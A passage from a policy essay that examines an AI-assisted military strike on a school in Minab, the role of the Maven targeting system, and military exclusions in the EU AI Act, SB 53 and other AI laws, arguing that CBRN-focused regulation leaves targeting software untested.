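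Maven's part in the strike is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that Maven recommended the site for attack and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had cited sources who blamed people, and it called the early speculation about AI wrong. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a person made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

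These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people left a false record in place, software turned it into a recommendation, and people approved the attack. It is harder to know whether the strike would have happened without Maven. Someone compiling the list by hand could have used the same false record, but the slower pace would have left more time to look at a recent photograph.

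Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. It can also happen without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer may be honest, but a company that doesn't know how a customer uses its model can hardly have tested the model for that use.

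Minab therefore supports part of the critique. An army had put a commercial model into a targeting system, and the army's attack killed far more people than any known CBRN attack that used AI. But none of the reported findings involves personal data from a commercial model, and removing such data from Claude would not have corrected the record of the school. A more useful rule would require targeting software to show when someone last checked each site, and not to recommend any site last checked too long ago. This would apply traceability to the intelligence as well as to the model.

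### Military exclusions in AI law

Several AI laws leave out military uses or limit how they count.

| Law | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | National defence; members also need not apply it to activities that protect national security |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | AI used only for defence or national security |
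| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Lawful activity by the federal government, when judging catastrophic risk |

The EU's exclusion covers only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties under the Act if an army also buys it. But the four risks that the Code of Practice always requires companies to assess do not include choosing targets in war.

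The strike on Minab killed three times as many people as SB 53's threshold of 50, but it would probably not count as the kind of event the law is meant to prevent. It involved no CBRN weapon, and by most accounts people supervised the system. The law's exclusion for federal activity covers only lawful conduct, so it might not apply to a war crime, but the strike would still not meet the rest of the definition.

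Armed forces must still follow the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to verify their targets. The UN mission applied that rule to the Minab strike, but its judgement came almost seven months later, and US officials did not reply to its requests for information. A law that required testing before use could apply before a strike.

### Who is responsible for the gap

People who worry about CBRN weapons can reply that rare events deserve attention when they are severe enough. A 1% chance of a biological attack that kills ten million people equals 100,000 expected deaths, more than 600 times the toll at Minab. This is a good reason to test models for help with biological weapons, but a government can do that and test targeting software too. Targeting and intelligence systems might also contribute to a much larger disaster. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which commercial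 models often escalated conflicts unpredictably, which would be most dangerous between states with nuclear weapons.

Many people who warn of existential risk have also campaigned against military AI. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, who now heads Google DeepMind, both signed it. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction makes people indifferent to AI in war. But the ban would not have covered Maven, which makes recommendations to people rather than attacking without human control. A leader's signature also does not bind a company for long. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, after its staff protested against its work on Project Maven, the programme behind the present system. It dropped the promise in 2025.

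The history of the EU's military exclusion suggests that states' own interests mattered more than the existential framing. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, exempted systems used only for military purposes. In December 2022, five months before the *Statement on AI Risk*, the member states' governments agreed to exempt defence and national security as well. The EU's treaties leave national security to each country, and governments had their own reasons to protect that power.

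Khlaaf and colleagues could still answer that CBRN scenarios make the gap easier to overlook. These scenarios are mostly about what terrorists and hostile states might do, so a government can take them seriously without opening its own forces to inspection. Executive Order 14110, for example, put the reporting duties on companies and left the government's own military and intelligence uses to a separate memorandum, which President Biden signed a year later.
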